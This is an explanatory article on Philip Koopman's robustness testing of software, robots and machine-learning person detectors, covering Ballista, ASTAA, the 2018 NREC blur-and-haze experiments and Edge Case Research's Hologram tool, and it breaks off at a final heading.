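# Philip Koopman's Robustness Testing of Machine-Learning Perception

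## From software robustness testing to testing perception

Robustness testing means giving software invalid, extreme or odd inputs and recording whether it still behaves acceptably. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, helped develop the method for operating systems in the 1990s. He and his colleagues later applied it to robots and, by 2018, to perception systems, which turn sensor data into a list of the objects around a robot or self-driving vehicle. The tests had to change because many perception systems rely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

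Koopman has worked on embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars and gas pipelines, since about 1980 and on self-driving safety since the mid-1990s, he said in *514*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Embedded. He taught at Carnegie Mellon until 2025. He originated UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous systems, according to Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025).

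Much of the robot work took place at the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), a unit of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute that develops prototypes for government and industry clients. Koopman's main partner was Michael Wagner, who had built lunar rovers and Antarctic research robots at the university, according to The Org's *Michael Wagner*. Their collaboration led to a company, Edge Case Research, in 2014, with Wagner as chief executive and Koopman as chief technology officer (Ansys Advantage, 2020). The magazine's owner, the simulation-software firm Ansys, has a stake in the story because it sells a product built on Edge Case's technology and co-led a $7 million investment in the company (Davidson, 2019, *Pittsburgh self-driving safety firm Edge Case announces $7 million in funding*). By October 2024, when Nathan Parker replaced Wagner as chief executive and Wagner became chief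 product officer, an Ansys representative chaired the board, according to Edge Case Research's *Edge Case Appoints Nathan Parker as New Chief Executive Officer*.

Wagner and Koopman were involved in both the university's research and the company's products, so the two are easy to confuse. The perception experiments came from NREC. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) reported them and has eight authors, including Wagner and Koopman. In a 2018 blog post with the same title, Koopman announced the paper as the work of "our NREC autonomy validation team". Edge Case Research produced the commercial tools: Switchboard, which tests software interfaces, and Hologram, which looks for weaknesses in perception systems.

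### Bad values for operating systems

Most software tests confirm that a program handles the inputs its designers expected, so they can miss failures caused by unexpected inputs from other parts of the system. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, gave the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not cope with the new rocket's flight conditions.

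Their tool, Ballista, tested one software function at a time. A function takes parameters, and each parameter has a data type, such as an integer, a piece of text or an open file. For every data type, the team wrote a short list of values, some ordinary and some likely to cause errors. The integers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest integer the machine can hold, and the files included one that the test had already deleted. Ballista then called the function with the combinations of these values. For "read", which copies data from a file into memory, 13 file values, 15 memory buffers and 16 lengths gave 3,120 tests. Functions share data types, so 20 lists were enough to test 233 functions.

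An automatic test also needs a way to decide whether the software passed. Working out the correct result for tens of thousands of calls was impractical, so Kropp and colleagues settled for "doesn't crash, doesn't hang," a specification they called almost trivial. The operating system reports crashes, and a timer detects hangs.

Even mature operating systems failed to meet this low standard. On the ten tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least once. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10% on the best system to 23% on the worst, and on three of the ten a single function could crash the whole machine. These rates describe how software responds to a hand-picked list of awkward values, and Kropp and colleagues wrote that robustness testing does not aim to predict failure rates in normal use. They also noted that Ballista could not detect what they called a Silent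 failure, in which a function should report an error but finishes without doing so.

### Robots and safety rules

The method was harder to apply to robots. A robot's software typically consists of modules that exchange messages, and much of it relies on feedback. For example, one module commands the wheels, sensors measure the motion, and the next command depends on that measurement. Testers learn very little from sending a single bad message to a module that is still starting up.

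Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), which NREC developed with funding from a US Army programme office, tested robots while they were running. It intercepted messages between a robot's modules, altered a few and passed the rest on unchanged. For example, a test might choose a time window and replace the speed value in every message of a certain type with an exceptional one. The unaltered messages kept the robot operating, so it could reach states where deeper faults might appear. One vehicle's speed-limit check failed only in reverse, because the software compared a negative speed with the limit.

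The criterion for passing a test also changed, because a software crash that stops a robot may do no harm, while a robot that keeps moving at the wrong speed can injure someone. Testers therefore wrote safety rules, such as one forbidding the robot to move while the emergency stop is engaged, and used a monitor to check the message traffic against them. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) described this approach as a stress test with run-time monitoring as its pass/fail detector.

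Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues reported in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018) that the team had tested 17 robots, autonomy systems and software libraries over five years. They analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of those projects. One of the bugs involved NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer stores when a calculation has no meaningful result. Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. When a robot's measured speed became NaN, the check for whether it was above the limit always returned false, and the robot accelerated indefinitely. The software would have passed Ballista's old criterion because nothing crashed.

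About 69% of the analysed bugs were plain crashes or hangs, though many of the systems had no written safety rules to break. In one system that had such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or hang.

Developers did not always welcome the reports. One team was told that a certain input could swing a robot arm into the robot's own base, but dismissed the finding because the input seemed implausible. A few weeks later they triggered the bug by accident and wrecked an expensive tool at the end of the arm.

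Hutchison and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared their method with other testing methods and that most of the systems were prototypes. NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* went further and presented ASTAA as a better tool for predicting the safety of deployed systems. The bug study supports only the narrower claim that the method finds real defects, some of them dangerous. It contains no failure rates from robots in service that could be used to check a prediction.

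Edge Case Research turned the approach into a product called Switchboard. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, lists Switchboard as the commercial version of ASTAA. According to Ansys Advantage, the US Army has used it since Edge Case Research's early days.

A second Army-funded project, Robustness Inside Out Testing (RIOT), addressed developers' frequent objection to such bugs, that the bad value could never reach the module in practice. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues started from a crash in a single module and worked outwards. They reduced the crash to a general rule about the module's inputs, found which external inputs influenced those values, and searched for external inputs that satisfied the rule. On a Husky, a small wheeled robot, the navigation module crashed when the product of two map values was negative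 or very large, and the search found ordinary-looking destinations on the map that caused this. The team had modified the Husky's code to use a message that the original software ignores, and without that change no external input could have triggered the crash.

### Boxes, scores and thresholds

A detector is a program that finds people in a camera image, and the detectors here are neural networks. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with a few for each pixel to record its colour and brightness. The network passes these numbers through a long series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds neighbouring values to produce new grids, in which high numbers mark where a pattern appears. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The last layers output a list of rectangles, or boxes, each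 with a label such as "person" and a detection score, here between 0 and 1.

During training, developers run the network on many images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes, and an algorithm adjusts the multipliers a little at a time to bring the output closer to those boxes. The hand-drawn labels are the ground truth, the record of what is in each picture. A higher score means that the network has computed stronger evidence for a detection, but the score is not necessarily a probability, so detections that score 0.8 may not be correct 80% of the time.

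A detector puts out many boxes with low scores, most of them worthless, so engineers set a threshold and discard everything below it. Suppose a street scene contains two pedestrians. The detector gives 0.95 to the one in the open, 0.45 to the one beside a light pole, and 0.30 to a shadow that looks vaguely like a person. A threshold of 0.5 removes the pedestrian by the pole from the output sent to the vehicle's other software. This is a false negative, a real object that the system misses. A threshold of 0.4 keeps both pedestrians and removes the shadow. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the shadow too, which is a false positive, an object that the system reports but that isn't there.

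Now suppose that a little haze lowers the second pedestrian's score from 0.45 to 0.28. If the shadow still scores 0.30, no threshold can keep that pedestrian and reject the shadow. The engineers must accept either missing the pedestrian, in which case the vehicle may not brake, or detecting the shadow, in which case it may brake hard and risk being hit from behind. Koopman's NASA slides show a missed person next to a light pole, a missed cyclist, and a lane marking that the detector reported as an object. Pezzementi and colleagues used this trade-off to measure the damage from blur and haze, by counting the false positives per image that one would have to tolerate to keep detecting a given person.

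### Why perception needed a different test

ASTAA's monitor could catch the runaway robot because somebody had written down a speed limit, but no comparable document exists for detecting pedestrians. "There really aren't any rules for detecting a pedestrian," Wagner told Ansys Advantage. People come in every size and posture, carry umbrellas, push prams and stand half hidden behind parked cars. An engineer who could specify all this in terms of pixels would have little need for a neural network. Koopman writes in his slides that machine learning has "no requirements". The training images take the place of a specification, and it is hard to show that they are complete.

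The failures are also hard to notice. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian still returns a well-formed list of boxes on time, with one box missing. This closely resembles the Silent failure that Ballista could not find, and a monitor for crashes and hangs will not catch it. Spotting the error requires knowing that a pedestrian was there. In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan noted that manual test suites tend to be small because human annotation of real-world data is so expensive.

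The standard defences also don't carry over to perception. Hutchison and colleagues judged that routine checks on incoming values would have prevented most of the robot bugs. Checks on single values would have stopped 58, checks for consistency between values would have stopped 40, and only 14 would have got past both. A program can reject NaN as invalid, but it can't reject a hazy photograph on the same grounds, because every pixel holds a valid number. Rejecting every imperfect image isn't practical either, because the vehicle would rarely be able to move.

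For other software that is too complicated to verify, Koopman recommends a doer/checker arrangement. The doer performs the normal work and can be as complex as needed, including neural networks. The checker is a small, conventional program, built to a much stricter standard, that triggers a safety response such as a stop when behaviour leaves a region known to be safe. Safety depends entirely on the checker. This arrangement suits a motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, because finding a good path through traffic is difficult, but checking that a proposed path stays at least two metres from every listed object takes only simple geometry.

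The weak point is the phrase "every listed object", because the list comes from the perception system. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the checker measures the path against a list with nobody on it and approves a route through that person. Adding a radar or laser scanner helps in part, since it can detect something solid ahead without recognising it. But distinguishing a post from a person about to step off the kerb is also a perception problem, and a checker that could do it reliably would be a second perception system that needed its own tests. In his slides, Koopman listed traditional software validation for an autonomous vehicle's controls and doer/checker for its planning algorithms, but put only question marks beside the machine-learning part. He called perception "a uniquely difficult assurance challenge".

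The NREC team tested perception by altering pictures whose contents were already known. These slightly degraded images took the place of the exceptional values used in software robustness testing. People still recognise a pedestrian in a slightly blurred photograph, so a box drawn on the sharp version stays correct for the blurred one, and nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. Koopman's slides attribute early experiments of this kind, with blur and simulated camera faults, to the RIOT project.

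## The 2018 experiment: how small image changes affected person detectors

*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* measured how slightly degrading images changed the performance of several leading person detectors. In a November 2018 blog post, *Webinar on Robustness Testing of Perception*, Koopman credited Zachary Pezzementi and Trenton Tabor with the work on perception systems and image degradation. His robustness-testing team at NREC worked with them on the stress tests.

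Each test begins with an image in which someone has drawn a box around every visible person. A mutator, a procedure that alters an image in a controlled way, makes a degraded copy. The testers run the detector on both images and compare its outputs with the hand-drawn boxes. They can then strengthen the mutator and repeat the comparison. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a later method that makes simulated bad weather more severe step by step until the detector fails.

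Both versions of the picture show the same person in the same pose against the same background, so any difference in the detector's output comes from the mutator. Real photographs rarely allow such a clean comparison. Photographs of an orchard taken on a clear afternoon and a misty morning would also differ in light, shadows and where the person is standing.

Some mutators, such as the Gaussian blur in Koopman's NASA slides, need only the image's pixels. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, giving nearer pixels more weight. Averaging over a wider area gives a stronger blur. A sharp edge, such as a sleeve against a leaf, becomes a gradual change in colour.

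The slides also include an older and better-known way of fooling neural networks, from a 2013 study in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a bus and a network stopped recognising it. Such adversarial attacks involve searching for pixel changes that will mislead a particular network. Koopman stressed in his post announcing the paper that perception can fail without any such attack. Blur and haze take little computing power to simulate, aren't designed to defeat a network, and will both affect any camera used outdoors for long enough.

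### Pictures from the orchards

NREC had plenty of suitable images because it had been building driverless tractors. According to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, these tractors had driven more than 2,400 km autonomously while working in a citrus orchard. Their main limitation was difficulty detecting people who were lying on the ground or partly hidden by branches and weeds. Laser scanners alone could not solve the problem because, as *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) explains, a laser cannot distinguish people from some of the plants that a tractor should drive over.

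The team recorded video in apple and orange orchards between 2013 and 2015, from a tractor and a pickup truck. People in various outfits stood, crouched, walked, fell into view and lay on the ground. Trained staff drew boxes around them. The benchmark has 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 images without people. The empty images are useful for counting false positives, since any person detected in them is an error. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, so the 76,000 images show far fewer distinct situations.

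Each recording came from a stereo pair of cameras, mounted 20 cm apart and taking 7.5 pictures a second. This low frame rate was enough because the vehicles moved slowly. The 2018 team needed distances for its two new mutators and could calculate them from the stereo pictures.

Pezzementi and colleagues ran four detectors on the benchmark. Three came from research on city streets, including MS-CNN, a neural network that looks for candidate regions at several image resolutions to find people of different sizes. The fourth was NREC's own design, which used more of the image around each candidate. The three urban detectors had performed well on city streets but did less well in the orchards, where NREC's detector substantially outperformed them. The mutators make a much smaller change than a move from streets to orchards. They keep the place and the person the same and only reduce the picture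 quality.

The 2018 paper's abstract does not name the dataset. It was probably the orchard images, because the experiment needed stereo pictures of labelled people, the same two researchers led both projects, and MS-CNN appears in the results of both.

### Why haze depends on distance

Haze does two things to a picture. Particles in the air scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera from other directions. The standard model in computer vision combines the two effects for each pixel:

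I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, and I is the brightness the camera records. The fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera, t, depends on the distance d and the density of the haze, β.

If β = 0.02 per metre, about 82% of the light from a person 10 metres away gets through the haze, since t = exp(−0.2). At 50 metres, t = exp(−1), and only 37% gets through. This is fairly thick haze. Contrast falls to 5% of its original value at about 150 metres, and meteorologists call anything that cuts visibility below a kilometre fog.

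An example with invented brightness values shows how haze reduces the contrast available to a detector. On a scale from 0 to 255, a dark jacket has a brightness of 40, the leaves beside it 100, and the haze 220. In clear air, the jacket and leaves differ by 60. At 10 metres, the jacket rises to about 73 and the leaves to 122, a difference of 49. At 50 metres, the values are about 154 and 176, a difference of 22. The haze term A(1 − t) is the same for two things at equal distance, so it cancels out when their brightnesses are subtracted, and the contrast between them is multiplied by t.

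The result is different when the background is farther away than the person. Suppose the jacket is 10 metres from the camera, the trees behind it are 50 metres away, and both have a brightness of 40 in clear air. Haze raises the jacket to 73 and the trees to 154, so the person becomes easier to see. A mutator that applied the same haze to every pixel would leave the two equally bright.

*DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking the robustness of image classifiers, uses that simpler kind of haze. A single number sets the haze's density across the whole image, from 0, which leaves the image unaltered, to 1, which turns it into one solid colour. *DeepCert* acknowledges that this is a simplifying assumption, since realistic haze requires a more complex model. The NREC team instead built what it called a contextual mutator, which uses information beyond the image's own pixels, in this case stereo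 data.

Software calculates distance from a stereo pair by finding the same point in the left and right images and measuring how far it has shifted sideways. The shift equals the focal length in pixels times the spacing between the cameras, divided by the distance. With the orchard cameras' 20 cm spacing and an assumed focal length of 600 pixels, a point 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels, and a point 50 metres away by 2.4.

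Small matching errors therefore matter much more for distant objects. If the software misjudges the shift by one pixel, it places the nearer point between about 9 and 11 metres away, but the farther one between 35 and 86. The haze model above would then put the surviving light from the farther point between 18% and 49%, when the correct figure is 37%. A haze mutator that uses stereo data is more realistic than uniform haze, but it is still affected by these errors. Surfaces without texture, such as a clear sky, are also a problem because the software has little to match.

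### Defocus

A lens brings only one distance into perfect focus. Light from a point at any other distance spreads over a small disc on the sensor, and the overlapping discs make that part of the picture blurry. For objects much farther away than the focal length, the width of the disc is roughly proportional to

|1/d − 1/d₀|

where d is the distance to the object and d₀ is the distance in focus. With the focus at 10 metres, the expression gives 0.1 for an object at 5 metres, 0.05 at 20 metres and 0.08 at 50 metres. An object 5 metres too close is thus blurrier than one 40 metres too far away.

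Gaussian blur of a single strength softens a person and the background equally, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a badly focused camera, which may leave the person blurred in front of sharp trees, or the reverse. A defocus mutator has to set the amount of blur for each part of the image according to its distance from the camera.

Stereo data suits defocus better than haze. The sideways shift between the two images is also proportional to 1/d, so the width of the blur disc depends directly on how much an object's shift differs from the shift at the focal distance. In the earlier example, that difference is 9.6 pixels for the point at 50 metres, so a one-pixel matching error changes its blur by only about a tenth. The same error made the haze estimate very inaccurate.

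### Measuring the damage in false alarms

A fall in a detection score is hard to interpret because one detector may give most people 0.9 and another 0.6, and both may work well. The important measure is how many false detections score as high as the person does.

For this reason, the NREC team converted scores into false-positive rates. They set the detection threshold at the score the detector gave one labelled person, then counted the average number of false positives per image at that threshold. This is the false-positive rate that engineers must accept to keep detecting that person. The team repeated the calculation using the person's score in the altered image. The ratio of the two rates shows how much the alteration degraded detection.

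As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector runs on 10,000 images and gives one pedestrian a score of 0.9. If only 10 false detections score at least that high, detecting the pedestrian requires accepting 0.001 false detections per image. Suppose a little blur then lowers the pedestrian's score to 0.2, and 100,000 false detections score at least that high. The required rate is now 10 per image, which is 10,000 times higher.

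A camera like the one in the orchards takes 7.5 pictures a second. At 0.001 false positives per image, a vehicle with that camera would get a false alarm about every two minutes and 13 seconds, which would already be a nuisance if the vehicle braked each time. At 10 false positives per image, it would get 75 false alarms a second and could not operate. In practice, the engineers would keep the higher threshold and the vehicle would miss the pedestrian.

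One illustration in the paper shows photographs in which moderate blur or haze affected MS-CNN. The hand-drawn box is green, the detector's boxes from before the alteration are blue, and those from after it are red. In every photograph, the required rate of false positives rose by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

NREC's orchard benchmark scores detectors at false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per image, a hundredfold range. If an image alteration caused a thousandfold rise in the rate required to detect a person, someone detected at the strictest setting before the alteration would then require a rate of at least 1 per image. That is ten times the benchmark's most lenient setting, so the detector would get no credit for finding that person at any setting.

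These photographs are selected worst cases, which the caption describes as the images with the largest change in MS-CNN's performance. They prove that the failure exists but don't show how often it happens, since a few such images could come from a detector that fails in this way on one picture in 10,000 or on half of them. They also don't show the average change in performance or how MS-CNN ranks against the other detectors.

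The abstract's broader claim is that performance in some cases "drops catastrophically in response to barely perceptible changes", with both the ordinary and the contextual mutators. Koopman uses the word brittleness for a large change in output caused by a tiny change in input. A person comparing the two images would have no reason to expect different outputs, so a developer is unlikely to find the problem by eye.

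The measure can also record a miss when a detector has plainly found the person. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the hand-drawn one enough, and the usual test divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. The orchard benchmark's main curves use a minimum of 0.5. If a detector's box is 40 pixels wide and sits 10 pixels to the side of a label of the same size, the overlap is 0.6 and the detection counts. If it sits 15 pixels to the side, the overlap is 0.45 and the detection counts as a miss. NREC reduces this effect in its rankings by averaging the results over several minimum overlaps, from 0.3 to 0.7.

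The required rate also describes single images, while most vehicles track objects across frames. Tracking software can fill in a missed detection and discard a false alarm that appears only once. In *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* (2020), Koopman accepted that missing an object in one frame out of ten may do no harm if the misses are infrequent and random, but he warned that they may instead cluster around certain environments or types of object. Haze and poor focus are likely to produce such clusters because they persist from frame to frame. Haze that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide the same pedestrian in the next, leaving the tracker with no detections to use.

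### Predicting the effect of realistic haze and blur

Contextual mutators take a lot of work to use. Testers need recordings from two calibrated cameras and software that calculates a distance for every part of the image. Many existing image collections do not meet these requirements. The Caltech pedestrian benchmark, for example, has video of city streets but no stereo images.

The 2018 paper found that a detector's robustness to the ordinary mutators sometimes predicted its robustness to the contextual ones, so testers can sometimes do without the extra data. A team with only single-camera pictures could then apply plain blur, measure how much a detector's performance drops, and get an idea of how it would handle real defocus. The team could also test several detectors this way and do the stereo work only for the few that perform well.

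A plausible reason for this is that all parts of a standing person are at nearly the same distance from the camera, so realistic haze affects the whole body almost uniformly. A uniform mutator of the right strength will therefore produce nearly the same pixels inside the person's box. The differences are mainly in the background, and they should matter most for a detector that relies heavily on what surrounds the person. In the example of the dark jacket against distant trees, uniform haze would misrepresent whether the person stands out.

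The prediction holds only "in some cases", which limits the saving. A team that applies only uniform blur cannot tell from the results whether the prediction holds for its detector. To find out, it would need to run the contextual version on at least a sample of stereo images.

Six of the eight authors later wrote about the subject again with three new colleagues. Their 34-page paper, *Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021), appeared in the journal Field Robotics.

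## Hologram: finding perception weaknesses in unlabelled video

The blur and haze experiment in *Putting image manipulations in context* used images on which people had already drawn the correct boxes. Companies that test self-driving cars record far more video than they could label this way. Labelling one hour of driving takes about 800 hours of human work, according to Ansys Advantage. The figure appears to come from Carol Reiley, co-founder of the self-driving company Drive.ai. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data* reports that she gave it to IEEE Spectrum. Drive.ai was developing software to speed up labelling, so it had a reason to stress how long manual labelling takes, but the number is plausible. At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames, so 800 hours of work comes to about 27 seconds per frame.

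A fleet of 100 test cars, each recording for eight hours a day, would produce 800 hours of video daily. Labelling one day's video would take 640,000 hours, a year's work for about 320 people. Developers therefore label a small fraction and store the rest, which may contain detection failures that nobody has noticed. Edge Case Research conceived Hologram in 2018 to search the stored video without labels.

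### Comparing two runs of the same video

Hologram runs the recorded video through the system under test and saves a list of the objects detected in each frame. It then alters the video slightly and runs it through the same system again. The alteration is typically blurring, according to Ansys, but can also be sharpening. Either change is small enough that a person would still recognise everything in the picture. The software then compares the two lists for each frame and marks the objects whose detection changed substantially.

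*Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, a patent application by Doonan, Myers and colleagues, including Koopman, describes this comparison between baseline results and results with altered inputs. The European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (2022) covers a very similar method, although the record does not name the applicant. That method starts with a pair of sensor data streams, alters at least one, and compares the two resulting detection lists to find weaknesses. The wording covers any sensor data, so it could include laser scans as well as video.

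Hologram assumes that if a slight disturbance to the image makes the system miss a person, the system may also miss people in similar conditions. Suppose a slight blur lowers one pedestrian's detection score from 0.95 to 0.92 and another's from 0.60 to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the system finds both people in the original video but misses the second in the blurred version. A little mist or a dirty lens might have the same effect, so Hologram treats the second pedestrian as a weak detection. Ansys Advantage describes such disturbances as predictive of misses but gives no figures for how often the prediction is right.

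On the tool's timeline, orange bars mark weak detections and red bars mark suspected false negatives. Hologram can't confirm the false negatives because it has no ground truth to show that an object was there. The exact rules are proprietary, and Ansys mentions "several defect analysis algorithms" on its product page without describing them.

### A flickering stop sign

In an invented example, a car approaches a stop sign in front of a leafy tree. The detection threshold is 0.5, and the software marks a detection as weak if blurring lowers its score by more than 0.2.

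| Frame | Score in original video | Score in blurred video | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | None |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | None |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.41 | Weak detection |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Suspected miss |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.30 | Weak detection |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Suspected miss |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.52 | Weak detection |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.90 | None |

In frames 3 and 5, the sign is on the first list but not on the second. In frame 7, it is on both lists, but its score has dropped by 0.26. In frames 4 and 6, the sign is on neither list, so comparing the lists can't expose the miss. The software can flag a possible miss there only by looking at the neighbouring frames, where the sign appears in almost the same place.

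Hologram works on recordings, so it can use later frames as well as earlier ones, while a car on the road has only the frames up to the present. If the car's detector first reported the sign in frame 7, its output would not show that it had missed the sign a moment before.

An analyst then looks for the triggering condition, the feature of the scene that combines with a weakness in the system to cause the failure. Typical candidates are glare, low contrast and a cluttered background. The analyst tags the sign with a suspected cause, such as "leaves behind sign", and checks whether other signs with the same tag also have weak detections. Suppose 18 of 40 signs in front of leaves (45%) have weak detections, but only 8 of 160 other signs (5%) do. The leaves are then a plausible cause, though shade from the trees could also explain the difference. According to Ansys Advantage, analysts can use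 the tags in the analyses required by Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), a standard for hazards that arise even when no part has broken.

### From finding weaknesses to retraining

Edge Case Research also intended to use the flagged video to improve the detector. Koopman's slides for NASA show a loop in which a fleet supplies recordings, Hologram tests the neural network on them, and the results feed into further training. In the application by Doonan and colleagues, software isolates the scenes that contain weaknesses, a person may relabel them, and developers retrain the network on the corrected scenes. People still have to draw boxes, but only for a small, selected part of the video.

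The patent claims, which Prosecution Insights summarises, also cover repeating the test after retraining and comparing the weaknesses found before and after. Developers would keep retraining until it brought no meaningful improvement, and then redesign the system. In February 2026 a US patent examiner issued a non-final rejection of the claims under review, mainly because earlier patent applications had already described the steps.

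The number of weaknesses could fall without the detector missing fewer people. Training on blurred images could make its output steadier while leaving some pedestrians undetected in both runs. A detector that never reported anything would produce two identical empty lists, so Hologram would find no weaknesses. Developers would need to check the retrained network against some labelled video they had kept out of training.

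### Failures that depend on context

In his 2019 keynote, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman said that Hologram could use unlabelled video to find failures that depended on an object's surroundings. His NASA slides show the missed cyclist, the missed person beside a light pole and the misread lane marking, as well as a person the detector missed in front of a dark vehicle.

The surroundings may explain two of the misses. A pole adds a long vertical edge next to the person's outline, and a dark vehicle reduces the contrast between dark clothes and the background. Photographs of the failures cannot confirm these explanations. Testers could check the effect of the pole by moving the person away from it, or by editing it out of the image, and running the detector again.

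The best-known example involves yellow clothing. Ansys Advantage describes a detector that repeatedly identified pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest. The magazine attributes the miss to training data that contained no such vest. Koopman describes what is probably the same finding more cautiously in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He writes that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing and had "apparently not been trained in rain or in construction zones". People often wear bright yellow in both settings. Neither account says whether Hologram found the failure.

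A later failure involving high-visibility clothing has a different cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, tested automatic emergency braking by driving three car models towards a dummy on a track, in the dark or in weak light. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy when it wore reflective strips, according to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025). The strips were on black clothing, so a lack of yellow clothing in the training data cannot explain these collisions.

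The IIHS tests also produced failure rates. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that, across all the clothing and lighting conditions, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. The researchers could calculate these rates because they placed the dummy themselves and could count every collision. Koopman's examples show that certain detectors failed in certain scenes, but they don't include comparable figures, and his slides describe the technology as "still in development". According to MfgRobots, he also cautioned that a meaningful analysis should pair recorded footage with the perception system it came from. A detector may fail on another company's video simply because the camera sits at a different height or the streets look different.

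### What a comparison without labels cannot detect

Hologram can't find an error that the original and blurred runs share. If a detector gives the construction worker a score of 0.05 in every original frame and 0.04 in every blurred one, the worker appears on neither run's list of detections, so Hologram flags nothing. This kind of miss is more dangerous than a flickering detection because the vehicle gets no warning in any frame. Hologram can also miss false positives, because a shadow that scores 0.9 as a pedestrian in both runs looks like a robust detection.

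According to Ansys's product page, SCADE Vision, which contains Hologram, runs the altered frames when the first run has detected objects of interest in the scene. This may add to the problem, because a lone pedestrian on an empty road, missed throughout the first run, might never get a second test.

Other perception tests use an independent standard. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) describe comparing the output of the system under test with that of a reference perception system observing the same scene. The reference might use better sensors or a different method, so it may find a person the other system overlooked. It can also make mistakes, but they are less likely to be the same ones. Hologram compares a neural network with itself, and blurring the image does not add any information about yellow vests that the network lacked.

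Comparing neighbouring frames can reveal some of these misses. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Arizona State University developed another test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Hannover Messe reported that it checks, for example, that objects do not suddenly appear or vanish between frames. Such a rule would catch the stop sign in frames 4 and 6 even without a blurred copy. It can also raise false alarms, because a pedestrian who steps behind a van also disappears from view. It cannot catch an object that the detector misses in every frame, because that object never appears or vanishes in the detector's output.

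Sharpening is another partial remedy. If it raises a missed pedestrian's score from 0.45 to 0.55, the person appears on the second list, and comparing the two lists reveals the miss. This works only for people whose scores were already close to the threshold, so the worker who scored 0.05 would probably remain undetected.

The opposite problem is that some disagreements do not matter. Hoss (2023) points out that missing an object can be safe if it is far enough away, and that a correct detection can be unsafe if the system misjudges the object's speed. A weak detection of a parked car 150 metres away on a side street may have no effect on the drive. Blur can also correct an error. If a shadow scores 0.55 as a pedestrian in the original video and 0.30 in the blurred version, the software registers a lost detection, although the blurred result is correct.

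A person looking at a flagged frame will usually recognise a shadow or a distant parked car and dismiss the false alarm. Reviewing only the flagged frames takes much less work than labelling the whole recording, which is the main practical argument for Hologram. But because reviewers see only what the software flags, they can't find the failures it misses.

For this reason, the results cannot provide an error rate. Suppose Hologram flags 1,000 objects in a month of video and reviewers confirm that 600 are real misses. The reviewers would see the same 600 whether the detector missed 800 objects in total, of which Hologram found three quarters, or 60,000, of which it found 1%.

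Koopman (2021) lists false-negative and false-positive detection rates among the indicators that developers can use to check their safety claims. Measuring these rates requires ground truth, such as labels on a random sample of the video. At the reported rate, a ten-hour sample would take about 8,000 hours to label, or roughly a year's work for four people. A large developer can afford that, but rare failures may not appear in such a small sample. Hologram complements labelling because it can search far more video for those failures.

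### The commercial product

Edge Case Research initially had broader plans for Hologram. IoT Evolution World's *Edge Case Research and Kaarta Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a tool that would create new test scenarios from recorded data by changing the lighting, the weather and the positions of cars and pedestrians. Ansys's descriptions of SCADE Vision focus on a simpler method, comparing original video with slightly altered video.

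Symonds (2019) reported in *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* that Ansys gained a seat on Edge Case Research's board through its June 2019 investment. In September, Ansys (2019) announced an agreement to build Hologram into its simulation products. It also said it had included the underlying capabilities in its work with the carmaker BMW.

In Ansys Advantage, Ansys claims that SCADE Vision finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual analysis, but does not identify the video or detector used or explain what counted as a discovery. The speedup also depends on which failures one includes. A person labelling every frame would find the construction worker whom the detector missed throughout, but the automated comparison might not.

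The company now goes by the name Edge Case. In August 2025, the self-driving truck developer Torc hired it to assess Torc's safety case, the structured argument and evidence that its trucks are safe to run without a driver. Torc's announcement (2025) describes Edge Case as an independent assessor and does not mention Hologram.

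## What image stress tests can show about driving safety

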